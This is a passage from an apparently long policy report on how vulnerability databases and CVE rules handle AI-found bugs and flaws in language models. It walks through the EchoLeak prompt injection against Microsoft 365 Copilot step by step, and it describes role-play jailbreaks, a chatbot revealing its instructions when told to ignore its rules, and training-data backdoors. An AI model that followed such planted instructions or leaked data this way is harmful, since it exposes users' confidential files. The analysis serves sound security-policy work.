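| All of 2025 (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 42,000 | about 6,000 |
| 1 January to 13 November 2026 (VulnCheck) | 100,222 | 36,500 | about 64,000 |
| 1 January to 5 December 2026 (Epoch AI) | 109,348 | 39,000 | about 70,000 |

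The gap is still widening. The 17,223 records that Epoch AI counted for November would take nearly five months to enrich at the 2025 pace. 脆弱性ウォッチ's *2026年12月3日の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese website's list for one day in December, has 654 entries, or almost six days' work at that pace. The site marks 99 as critical and none as known to be exploited. One day on a small site is weak evidence of a trend, but the number is in line with November's average of 574 a day.

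Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the year's CVE count. At mid-year, the incident-response association FIRST still expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026). In September, CISA had already counted more than 67,000, and experts were projecting 96,000 for the year, Greig reports.

These misses help show how much of the growth comes from AI. Early in 2026, Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 records for the year. According to Infosecurity Magazine, his forecast did not account for new bug-hunting models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. By 5 December, the total was about 39,000 above his forecast. That excess is 64% of the increase over 2025, which fits Josh Bressers's view that AI is behind most of the increase.

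The match is rough because the excess also includes GitHub's old advisories, and Gamblin's original forecast must have included some bugs that people found with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of FIRST's mid-year forecast, adds that numbering authorities have been clearing backlogs and that the amount of software keeps growing. Ben Edwards, Gamblin's colleague at Empirical Security, pointed out at the CVE Program's July forum that a bug found by AI still needs human review before it becomes a CVE Record. AI probably accounts for more than half of the growth, but nobody has the data for an exact share.

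These are all flaws found by AI, not flaws in AI models, and any jailbreaks the CVE Program accepted would add to this total. AI-found flaws also add to the slowest part of the analysts' work. Booth said the number of CPE product names was growing too, largely because of discovery tools based on language models.

### Whether a longer list means more danger

Gamblin called his talk at the July forum "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He argued that the catalogue is growing partly because more organisations report flaws, including some that would once have gone undocumented. According to the CVE Program's notes, he said that words like "apocalypse" and "tsunami" push managers and suppliers into unproductive responses, and that people should judge security by how many flaws attackers exploit and how many get fixed.

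Several figures support him. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of CVEs, according to VulnCheck, and Trend Micro finds that critical flaws have roughly halved as a share of the total. In July, The Next Web reported from VulnCheck's data that roughly 200 CVEs had been exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Anthropic's public list of bugs found by its models had led to 126 published CVEs by then, and attackers were known to have used one of them.

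But if the list has doubled and the share exploited has stayed constant, twice as many flaws are being exploited. Other counts have also risen, though by less. Google's researchers found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher than the 2025 total. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to the KEV Catalog by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025.

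The share of published flaws that are exploited is a poor measure of safety. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate it, because the number of published flaws grew partly as more organisations gained the right to assign CVE IDs. If a software company starts assigning CVE IDs to minor bugs that it used to fix quietly, the exploited share falls, but its customers are no safer.

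Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, while the security firm Recorded Future puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72 the year before, according to Carrier Management (2026). The two firms evidently measure different things, but both report a decline. Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which helps them work out what the patch repaired and attack customers who haven't installed it.

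Gamblin is right that nobody needs to treat 100,000 flaws as equally urgent, and NIST's new criteria follow the same logic. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, made a similar choice in October. It now handles only high- and critical-severity reports in private and takes the rest as public issues, because more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below those levels.

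NIST has to choose which records to enrich before anyone knows which flaws attackers will use. A flaw enters the KEV Catalog only after someone has exploited it. If attackers used the flaws in 1.4% of the roughly 70,000 records in the table's last row, that would be about 980. The real number is probably lower, since attackers prefer widely used products, whose records NIST is more likely to have enriched. But a hospital using a product whose records NIST hasn't enriched could get its first warning after the attacks had begun.

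A directive CISA issued in June 2026 gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix a flaw. The deadline depends on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV Catalog, whether an attack can be fully automated, and how much control the attacker would gain.

Chris Nims of the bank Capital One suggested at the July forum that companies instead patch more and debate less. He said engineers can spend longer working out whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. Capital One uses AI to write fixes, and about 80% of those he discussed needed no changes from human reviewers. Patching more would make severity scores less important, but a company would still need to know which of its products had the flaw, the information NIST takes longest to produce.

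### NIST's plans for rebuilding the database

On 12 August 2026, NIST published a request for information with 30 questions about modernising the NVD. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency considers periodic scanning and manual repair increasingly inadequate and wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated". NIST asked which steps AI could take over and which should stay under human review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. Replies were due by 13 October.

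NIST had already started on some of the changes. It is building an AI tool for enrichment called V-etalon and revising the CPE naming standard, partly to suit hardware better, according to NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. The agency also announced a webinar on early results from using AI agents for enrichment. It is developing a console that would let suppliers add product names to the dictionary themselves. This might save as much time as the AI tools, because suppliers already know what their products are called.

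One reply came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and the Software Safety Institute. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek warn that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities. They propose four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, a much wider goal than speeding up NIST's analysts.

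Earlier in the summer, ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) had called for better coordination between agencies, newer infrastructure and an effort to regain users' trust. The need for coordination is clear from the inspector general's finding that NIST and CISA, which were using the same contractor, had duplicated enrichment work at least 21,000 times, at a cost to NIST of about $200,000.

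Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra welcomed AI for finding bugs but said he would not yet trust it to repair critical systems. Enrichment carries less risk than repair because an analyst can correct a wrong product name in the database, but a scanner that looks for the wrong name will miss the bug.

NIST also asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment driven by AI, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). For flaws in the models themselves, the difficulties start with product names.

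### What enrichment would mean for a model flaw

If a numbering authority assigns a CVE ID to a role-play prompt that gets a chat model to give a poison recipe, the database's analyst needs a product name, a range of affected versions and a release that contains the fix.

The model is the obvious product to list as affected, but people reach the same model through its developer's chat website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, where a different system prompt or an added filter may block the jailbreak. Finding out which products are affected would require trying the input many times on each one. NVD analysts work from public information, so the finder or the developers would have to do the testing and publish the results.

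Even with good test results, the analyst would have trouble deciding which models to list, because a CPE list has no field for a success rate. A product is either on the list or not. If the role-play works 40% of the time on one model and 1% of the time on another, listing both would hide a large difference, while listing only the first would imply that the second is unaffected.

Affected versions are easiest to identify for models that people download, because the file stays the same and a scanner could recognise it as it would a program. If users retrain or compress their copies, nobody knows whether the altered model still has the flaw until someone tests it. Versions are even harder to identify for a model that runs on its developer's servers. The developer can change the system prompt or the filters without changing the version name, so an accurate record may become wrong within days.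 CPE lists can describe configurations as well as versions, which might allow an entry such as "with reasoning switched off", but only if whoever reported the flaw included that detail.

The fixed release is the hardest of the three. A new model version may only make an attack less likely to work, as Gemini 3 Pro did for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an analyst listed the newer model as the fix, scanners would clear the alert for customers who were still exposed. If the analyst listed no fix, the alert would stay on permanently, and administrators would learn to ignore it. The hospital's scanner has nothing to inspect when the model runs on someone else's servers. The hospital could use advice instead, for example to stop its email assistant from sending messages without approval.

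Flaws in AI applications raise none of these problems, because the software around a model has a name, a version number and, after a repair, a corrected release.

NIST's priority criteria would do little to limit the number of model flaws it has to enrich, because two of the three depend on the product, not on how serious the flaw is. If federal agencies use a chat model, every jailbreak against it that has a CVE ID would qualify. The workload would then depend on what counts as one flaw. With one entry for each pairing of model and scenario, the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied would have produced at most 533 entries, or less than five days' work at NIST's 2025 pace. With one entry for each of the 8,648 successful attacks, the work would have taken about 75 days. Both estimates assume that enriching a jailbreak takes no longer than enriching a software bug, which is unlikely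 while CPE has no standard way to describe a jailbreak.

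## The CVE rules applied to a jailbreak and a prompt injection

A model flaw reaches NIST's analysts only if a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has given it a CVE ID. CNAs make that decision under the CNA Operational Rules, whose current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules mention artificial intelligence (AI) once, to stop CNAs from refusing an ID just because a product uses AI. For everything else about jailbreaks and prompt injections, CNAs have to interpret general rules that cover every kind of product.

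### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading something secret, altering something or stopping it working. The definition adds "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This addition matters for AI because a jailbroken chat model does something its developer prohibited, even though nobody has stolen or altered any data.

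Two rules narrow the definition. Under rule 4.1.2, a behaviour with no security impact should not count. An impact can be more access for the attacker, less availability for the target, or "another violation of security policy". Under rule 4.1.6, getting past an inherently imperfect method of detecting or limiting attacks should not count either. For example, a virus scanner will always miss some malicious files, and a missed file is not a new vulnerability in the scanner. The exclusion doesn't apply if the method is "fundamentally ineffective" or if the supplier's version of it has a specific flaw. The programme reworded this rule in August for clarity.

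Other rules favour assigning an ID. A product that someone has tampered with to make it malicious may count as vulnerable (4.1.8). CNAs must not base their decision on the type of technology alone (4.2.3). A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign an ID, so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue under one name (4.4.3). If a consensus later develops about such an issue, the programme must consider changing its rules.

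Only the rules that contain "must" are binding. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" leaves the choice to the CNA. Most of the rules that apply to a jailbreak are recommendations, so two careful CNAs can reach opposite decisions.

The supplier usually decides first. If it says a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. If it says none exists, the finder of an unpublished flaw has to open a formal dispute. For a published flaw, if the supplier refuses or does not respond for 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs.

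Few AI companies have said in advance how they would decide. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 of them. Of these companies, 64% had a channel for reports and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to mention them, while many application developers had generic policies that did not address AI security.

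### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE ID

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that they could steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email. Their target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they have access to. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, and describe how it got past four defences:

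1. The email asked for confidential project files in the tone of an ordinary request to a colleague. This wording got it past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed its instructions. These told Copilot to write the most sensitive details into a web address and include the address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links, but it recognised only one of two common ways of writing them, and the attack used the other.
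3. The address was supposedly that of an image, so the employee's software tried to load it automatically. The attacker no longer needed the employee to click on anything.
4. The software loaded images only from approved sites. The researchers therefore sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data with it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

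EchoLeak easily meets the definition of a vulnerability because it gave an outsider access to private files, and that loss of confidentiality is a security impact. Fooling the classifier would probably not have received a CVE ID by itself, because software that looks for hostile intent in ordinary language is bound to miss some. But the link filter had a specific hole, and data theft is a security impact regardless of which defences the attacker bypassed. Microsoft was also the CNA for its own product and decided that the flaw was a vulnerability, so under the rules other CNAs should agree.

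It was less obvious how many CVE IDs the attack should have. Flaws that a supplier can fix independently should normally have separate IDs, and Microsoft could have repaired the link filter without touching the Teams service. But the rules also advise CNAs to treat conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability, and the theft without a click needed every step. A version that required the employee to click needed only the first two steps. A stricter CNA might have published more than one record.

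The published record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes an "Ai command injection" in Copilot. It gives no version number, doesn't name the AI model behind Copilot, and carries a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

The repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe were also made in the application. Microsoft began stripping the troublesome links and images from incoming material, and reportedly let customers keep outside emails from Copilot in some situations. The record doesn't show whether the model became less likely to follow a command in an email. Another company using the same model would have learned little from the record about its own product. The CVE system handled EchoLeak well as an application flaw, but didn't have to address the model flaw.

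### A jailbreak that works on eight models

Suppose a researcher asks eight chat models from eight suppliers to play a chemist in a novel, and all eight give a poison recipe that their developers trained them to withhold. The researcher publishes the prompt and requests a CVE ID. CNAs must not give IDs to flaws that nobody expects to make public, so a jailbreak sold to a developer under a non-disclosure agreement cannot have one while it stays secret.

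The researcher first has to show a security impact. Nobody's private data has leaked, and the attacker has not altered or disabled anything. The researcher's best argument is that each developer has an explicit policy against giving out poison recipes and the prompt lets users violate it. A CNA can answer that the policy concerns safety or content, not security. The CVE Program's rules do not define "security policy", and they require CNAs to use their judgement about such violations.

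The rules on physical attacks suggest one way to decide whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Someone who takes a device apart has not normally found a vulnerability, but the attack counts if the supplier has a security feature, claim or policy meant to defend against it. By analogy, a jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about poisons would count if the developer had claimed that its safeguards prevent this. This is a sensible test of whether a product does what its supplier promised, but it would penalise openness, since a developer that published detailed safety claims could receive more CVE Records than one that made none.

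The next obstacle is the exclusion for imperfect defences. Refusal training is imperfect, as participants in Gray Swan's two earlier contests broke every model they were given, but it is less clear whether it counts as a detection method under the rule. A separate program that screens prompts for dangerous requests is a detector, like a virus scanner, whereas refusal is part of the model's own behaviour. A CNA that applied the exclusion to both would reject nearly every jailbreak, while one that applied it only to the screening program could accept some.

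The exception for "fundamentally ineffective" methods is also uncertain, because the rules don't set an attack success rate at which a defence counts as ineffective rather than imperfect. If the chemist prompt works 3% of the time, it looks like the occasional miss of a working safeguard, but if it works 95% of the time on all eight models, the researcher can argue that the safeguard does not work at all. A finder who wants to rely on the exception would have to supply the success rates, and the CNA would have to decide whether they were high enough.

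Two more rules support a CNA that wants to accept the jailbreak. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. One of its examples is old encryption methods that became insecure as computers grew faster. The advice to assign a CVE ID when in doubt also supports acceptance, but it doesn't apply to a CNA that has clearly decided the jailbreak has no security impact.

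I expect most suppliers would refuse. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty. The rules would allow a refusal if the CNA based it on the lack of a security impact or on the imperfect defence, but not if it refused only because the product was a model. If the same chemist prompt made a chatbot reveal another customer's messages, the case for an ID would be about as good as EchoLeak's.

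### How many IDs the jailbreak would get

If a CNA accepts the jailbreak, it has to decide how many vulnerabilities there are. The test is whether a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. Taken literally, this would give every prompt its own ID, because a developer can block one exact wording and leave all the others working. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied would then produce 8,648 records. Most CNAs would presumably say that blocking a sentence does not fix the weakness behind it, but they can't easily tell which prompts share a weakness.

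The CVE Program has rules for such uncertainty, but they conflict. The table shows how they apply to a single jailbreak that works on eight models.

| Rule | What the CNA concludes | Number of IDs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.6 | The jailbreak only gets past an imperfect defence | 0 |
| 4.2.12 | It is uncertain whether the eight cases are independently fixable | 1 |
| 4.2.13(1) | The models share the vulnerable code | 1 |
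| 4.2.13(2) | The models do not share the vulnerable code | 8 |
| 4.2.13(3) | It is uncertain whether they share it | 8 |
| 4.2.14(1) | The models rely on a common function or specification that has a secure use | 8 |
| 4.2.14(2) | The common function or specification has no secure use | 1 |
| 4.2.14(3) | It is uncertain whether a secure use exists | 8 |

A CNA that is unsure whether the cases are independently fixable assigns one ID, but if it is unsure whether they share code, it assigns eight. It could easily be unsure about both for the same jailbreak.

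None of the rules fits perfectly. Each company can retrain its own model, which suggests that the eight cases are independently fixable. That seems less likely if the weakness comes from a training method that all eight companies use, and blocking one prompt leaves the weakness in place. The rule on shared code is hard to apply because the behaviour comes from a model's weights. If seven of the eight models were lightly altered copies of the eighth, a CNA could reasonably treat the weights as shared code and assign one ID. If the eight companies trained their models separately, the CNA would have to decide whether similar training data or methods also count as sharing, which the rule doesn't mention.

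The rule on a common function or specification lets one ID cover every program that follows an unsafe technical standard. A CNA would have to stretch that rule to cover all eight models with one ID. The models perhaps share an unsafe design, since each accepts instructions in ordinary language and has no reliable way to tell a legitimate request from a trick, but no document specifies that design and no supplier maintains it.

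It fits better when many applications use one model. Suppose 100 companies connect the same model to their customers' email, and all 100 products fall for the same prompt injection. If there is a secure way to connect the model, each company that didn't use it gets its own CVE ID. Otherwise, one ID covers all 100 products.

The range of possible totals widens when there are several techniques. The contest had 27 strategies and 13 models. One ID for each strategy gives 27 records, while a separate ID for each model that a strategy defeats gives up to 351 (27 × 13). The total falls to one if the CNA cannot tell whether any of the strategies can be fixed independently, and to zero if it applies the exclusion for imperfect defences.

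CNAs could therefore turn the same contest results into 0, 1, 27, 351 or 8,648 records, and could cite the rules in support of any of these counts. A rise in the count might then mean only that a different organisation had assigned the CVE IDs, and nobody could compare one developer's total with another's.

CNAs can merge or split records after publication. With ordinary software, they might merge two records once an engineer has traced two crashes to one line of code. No comparable discovery is likely to establish how many vulnerabilities a jailbreak should count as, and every merger withdraws an ID that people may already have copied into their own lists.

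The supplier's right to decide first makes several IDs more likely than one. A supplier that is a CNA normally covers only its own products and must not assign IDs outside its scope. A single ID for all eight models would need an organisation with a wider scope, or an agreement among the suppliers. If three suppliers assigned IDs and five refused, a customer who searched the CVE list might conclude that the other five models were safe. The rules partly address this by allowing a record to list a product as "unknown", meaning that the flaw may affect it. A CNA with a wide enough scope could publish one record for the chemist prompt, list the models on which someone had confirmed it, and mark untested models as unknown.

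### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software for running models, thinks CNAs should normally avoid this problem by not giving IDs to models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* divides the flaws proposed for such IDs into three groups. Some are really bugs in the software that loads or serves a model, and these should get CVE IDs. Others involve tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain security. The rest are statistical behaviours common to machine learning, such as memorising training data or responding badly to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA thinks application developers should guard against these in their designs.

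NVIDIA's main analogy is SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website passes them to the database without checking them. The database runs the commands as it was designed to, so the vulnerability is in the website. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is in the same position as the database.

NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a flaw in a model deserves an ID:

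1. Did the model fail at the job its makers built it for, and did that failure breach security?
2. Does the flaw belong to this model alone, so that people could use an ID to find and repair it?

In almost all cases, NVIDIA answers no to both questions. It would say that each of the eight models in the example computed its answer as trained, and that the application should have detected or limited the prompt. The jailbreak also works on many models, which counts against an ID on the second question because a record would only repeat that language models can be jailbroken.

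The first answer depends on a narrow view of what a model is for. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about poisons intends it to refuse them, so a model that answers is not working as intended. NVIDIA also describes the CVE definition as covering only confidentiality, integrity and availability, and leaves out the words about violating a security policy. A CNA can still decide that a poison recipe has no security impact, but it would need to justify that decision.

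I find the database analogy weaker still. Web developers can reliably defend against SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the commands. Reddy and Gujral point out that prompt injection has no equally reliable remedy, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check. An application's developer can limit the damage but can't guarantee that the model will ignore a planted instruction.

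Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can build a secure application on a model that sometimes follows instructions from untrusted sources. If they can, the rule on common functions supports NVIDIA's view, and each carelessly built application should have its own ID; otherwise, the rule requires a single ID for the shared cause. EchoLeak gives NVIDIA some support, since Microsoft apparently stopped that theft by changing the application. But those changes removed one route for stolen data and don't prove that Copilot is safe from future injections.

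NVIDIA's second question is more useful, though the answer varies more than NVIDIA suggests. In the transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks taken from the weakest model failed on the most robust one, so a record of such an attack could help a customer choose between the two. Attacks taken from the most robust model worked on many models, and NVIDIA is right that attaching an ID for one of these attacks to a single model would do little to show who needed to act.

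A CNA could follow NVIDIA's position without breaking the rule against deciding by type of technology, as long as it looked at each case. When the CVE Program announced that rule in 2024, it wrote that "nothing is automatically out of bounds" and named cloud services and AI as examples. A CNA would violate the rule if it refused every flaw in a model because it was in a model. NVIDIA instead bases its argument on the nature of the flaws and allows an exception.

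Deliberately poisoned models are the exception. An attacker might plant examples in a model's training data so that it behaves normally until it sees a secret phrase, and then writes code with a security hole. A CVE ID can be useful here, as it is for an ordinary program, because users can check whether they have the file of poisoned weights and replace it if they do. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve an ID, but thinks that checking where data and weights come from is often better.

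This is consistent with the rule on products that someone has modified to be malicious. Another rule forbids IDs for general-purpose malicious code. A tampered copy of a legitimate model could therefore get an ID, but a model that criminals built from the start to write malware could not.

### The case for IDs at the level of the model

People were discussing this option before chatbots were common. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) used thought experiments to compare assigning a CVE ID to the algorithm used to train models with assigning one to an individual trained model. The advice given with an algorithm's ID could only be general, because people could deal with the problem at many levels. With an ID for one model and one threat to it, "the advice given could be more specific".

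For the chemist prompt, specific advice might be to move to a newer version on which the prompt rarely works or, until then, to keep the current model out of a product for teenagers. A general warning that jailbreaks exist does not help a customer make either decision. The specific advice would stay accurate for a downloaded model but could soon be out of date for a hosted one.

The 2021 work also identified difficulties that remain whether the ID is attached to the model or the algorithm. Organisations would struggle to find out which of their systems contain an affected model or one trained by a vulnerable algorithm. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning commonly publish without notifying anyone first, whereas other security researchers expect to warn suppliers.

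Keller writes in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, that without common identifiers, findings "scatter across blogs, repos, and individual advisories", so security teams struggle to recognise duplicates or compare severity. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that adding AI vulnerability standards to established frameworks such as the CVE Program "aligns with industry focus and needs".

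Both companies sell security products and would benefit from better data, but the problem Keller describes is real, and it is a reason to have some kind of shared list. That list could be the CVE list or one of the rival schemes for AI flaws, but either would still need a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same.

### What the AI working groups have decided

The CVE Program has been trying to write guidance on AI since 2024. Its AI Working Group began as a few extra meetings after a conference and turned into a regular group before anyone had given it a charter. In August 2024, according to the CVE Board (2024), which approves the programme's rules, the group was considering four subjects. It found flaws in AI tools straightforward. The other three raised harder questions:

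- Is it a vulnerability if an AI product gives poor answers?
- Is it a vulnerability if an organisation takes a model trained on medical conditions and gets poor answers about business?
- How should a record identify the version of a service that changes daily or more often?

The Board's notes suggest treating some of these questions, especially the one about versions, like existing problems with cloud services. The current tag for hosted services, which EchoLeak's record carries, shows customers that they have no copy on their own machines to update, but not which version of the service had the flaw.

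By January 2025, the group was drafting a statement of the programme's position on AI-related IDs (CVE Board, 2025). In April, it was preparing to review a first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal to add AI tags to CVE Records (CVE Program, 2025). The tags would make AI flaws much easier to count. By that summer, the group had compiled a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to help its work with the groups responsible for weakness types and severity scores (CVE Board, 2025).

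On 1 October 2025, the group presented a draft of the playbook, which covered prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. According to the CVE Board's minutes (2025), the group thought that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, although "most" allows exceptions. Board members wanted precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

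According to Keller, the group's early conclusions were that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector would generally not qualify for an ID, while one that exposes personal data or hidden functions could. Keller's account is second-hand, but it fits the exclusion for imperfect defences. By that account, EchoLeak would qualify and the chemist prompt probably would not.

The rules that took effect in August 2026 do not incorporate an AI playbook. They list six other documents that CNAs may need to consult, on subjects such as disputes and end-of-life products, and none is about AI. By then the programme had a more urgent AI problem in the ordinary software bugs that AI tools were finding. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July forum on the subject.

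A Root can give its own CNAs extra guidance on what counts as a vulnerability. A Root that oversaw several AI developers could therefore set a common policy on jailbreaks without waiting for a change to the main rules. CNAs under other Roots would not have to follow that policy.

### What already gets a CVE ID

CWE, the standard list of weakness types, has an AI working group that, according to Cisco, reviews proposals for AI-related entries. One such entry is CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that the model can't distinguish from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and the working group helped revise it.

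The number of CVE Records with this type roughly indicates how many prompt-related flaws the system already accepts. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer response team, lists 29, the newest from 11 November 2026. That is fewer than one in 10,000 of all CVE Records. GCVE's page with the same title listed 19 when its newest entry was from mid-October, and vuln.today's lists 17, the newest from November. The trackers evidently differ in what they include, so the rise from 19 to 29 is only weak evidence of growth.

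The number is tiny but has grown. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reported only one known entry in the National Vulnerability Database, as of September 2022, that discussed a vulnerability in a machine-learning model. That entry, CVE-2019-20634, involved copying the model in a Proofpoint spam filter to get emails past the filter. A spam filter is an example of inherently imperfect detection, so a CNA today might reject that report unless the way the product exposed its model counted as a specific flaw.

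Nearly all the recent records that the trackers describe concern applications. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, recorded a flaw that let a user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and run commands in another user's name. In MoviePilot, a malicious web page or torrent listing could make the program's agent run any command on the computer. Amazon found that a crafted prompt could bypass the human approval step in its Strands agent tools. These products have version numbers, and GitLab and Amazon released fixed versions.

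Some of the flaws also come from unsafe default settings, which CNAs should now normally treat as vulnerabilities if they allow direct exploitation. For example, the trading assistant Vibe-Trading by default gave its agent tools that could run commands.

One of the ten records that vuln.today summarises has no apparent connection with AI. It concerns building-control software from Johnson Controls that could load a malicious file from the wrong folder. The standard type for that flaw is CWE-427, so whoever classified the record probably typed an extra digit.

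CWE-1427 also misses relevant records. EchoLeak is the best-known prompt injection with a CVE ID, but Microsoft filed it under CWE-74, a broad category for injection attacks. According to the instructions for using CWE-1427, a jailbreak or an injection through third-party material might really be a different weakness, yet several of the records filed under it are injections through third-party material. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) avoided such labels and built a system of AI agents to classify records from 2021 to 2025 as unrelated to AI, related to the AI supply chain, or adversarial attacks on AI.

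A few CVE Records come close to describing a jailbreak. In November, VulnCheck assigned an ID to a flaw in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant revealed its hidden instructions when a user told it to ignore its rules. The record classes this as a minor loss of confidentiality. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes another chatbot, whose safeguards failed when users phrased forbidden requests as logical conditions. That record also classes the result as a disclosure of information.

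Someone who used the same trick to get either chatbot to write a poison recipe would find it much harder to get a CVE ID, even if the recipe were more dangerous than the hidden instructions.

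## Rating severity: CVSS and the attempts to score jailbreaks

A chatbot's poison recipe also fits badly into CVSS, because the score reflects the damage a flaw does to computer systems, and a poisoning doesn't damage any. AI developers and policy researchers proposed separate severity scales for jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after a dispute over one jailbreak led the US government to force two Anthropic models offline. An overloaded registry needs such a scale so that its staff can justify refusing or postponing most reports.

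### How CVSS works

A CVSS base score combines how easy an attack is with how much damage it does. Microsoft and NIST used version 3.1 to score EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. That version has eight metrics. Four describe ease: whether the attacker can work over a network, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to take part. Three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads from the faulty component to others under separate security control.

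Each answer has a fixed weight. The rater multiplies the four weights for ease together, and then by 8.22. For damage, a high loss counts as 0.56, a low one as 0.22 and none as 0, and the formula is:

damage = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

If the scope is unchanged, the rater multiplies the damage by 6.42, adds the ease of attack and rounds up to one decimal place. If the scope has changed, the damage counts for more and the total rises by a further 8%, up to the maximum of 10. A flaw that causes none of the three kinds of loss scores 0, however easy the attack is.

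### Two scores for EchoLeak

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) and NIST scored it 7.5 (high), according to the record GCVE reproduces. The two organizations agreed on six of the eight metrics.

| Metric | Microsoft | NIST | What happened in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network | The attacker sent an email |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | The attacker needed no unusual conditions |
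| Privileges required | None | None | The attacker had no account at the company |
| User interaction | None | None | The employee did not have to click on anything |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | An instruction in an email reached the company's other files |
| Confidentiality | High | High | Copilot could send out confidential documents |
| Integrity | Low | None | The email changed what Copilot wrote |
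| Availability | None | None | Copilot kept working |

NIST's and Microsoft's answers both give an ease score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. NIST's answers give a damage score of 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6, and a total of 7.5. Microsoft answered differently on scope and integrity, which raises the damage score to 4.7 and the total to 9.3. With only the scope answer changed, the total would have been 8.6, and with only the integrity answer changed, 8.2. Both are still in the high band.

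Microsoft's choice on scope looks reasonable. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) attributes the flaw to poor isolation between "trust boundaries" in Copilot, which meant text from a stranger could reach private data. But NIST could answer that Copilot already had permission to read those files. The user interaction metric is also debatable, because the theft began only when the employee asked Copilot a question. If asking that question counts as user interaction, Microsoft's score falls to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5.

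Such disagreements are common even for ordinary software. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) reports 82.2% agreement between NIST and Microsoft, apparently based on 320 metric values for 40 flaws. If the disagreements fell at random, the two would agree on all eight metrics for only about one flaw in five. The true share is probably higher, since some flaws are harder to rate than others. The two differences over EchoLeak are enough that a registry handling only critical flaws would accept it on Microsoft's score but postpone it on NIST's.

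### The same metrics applied to a poison recipe

Suppose a rater scores the role-play prompt for a poison recipe. The attacker works over a network and needs nobody else's help. The scores for the other metrics depend on how the rater interprets them.

| The rater's reasoning | Metrics that change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has read, altered or blocked any protected data | No loss of any kind | 0.0 |
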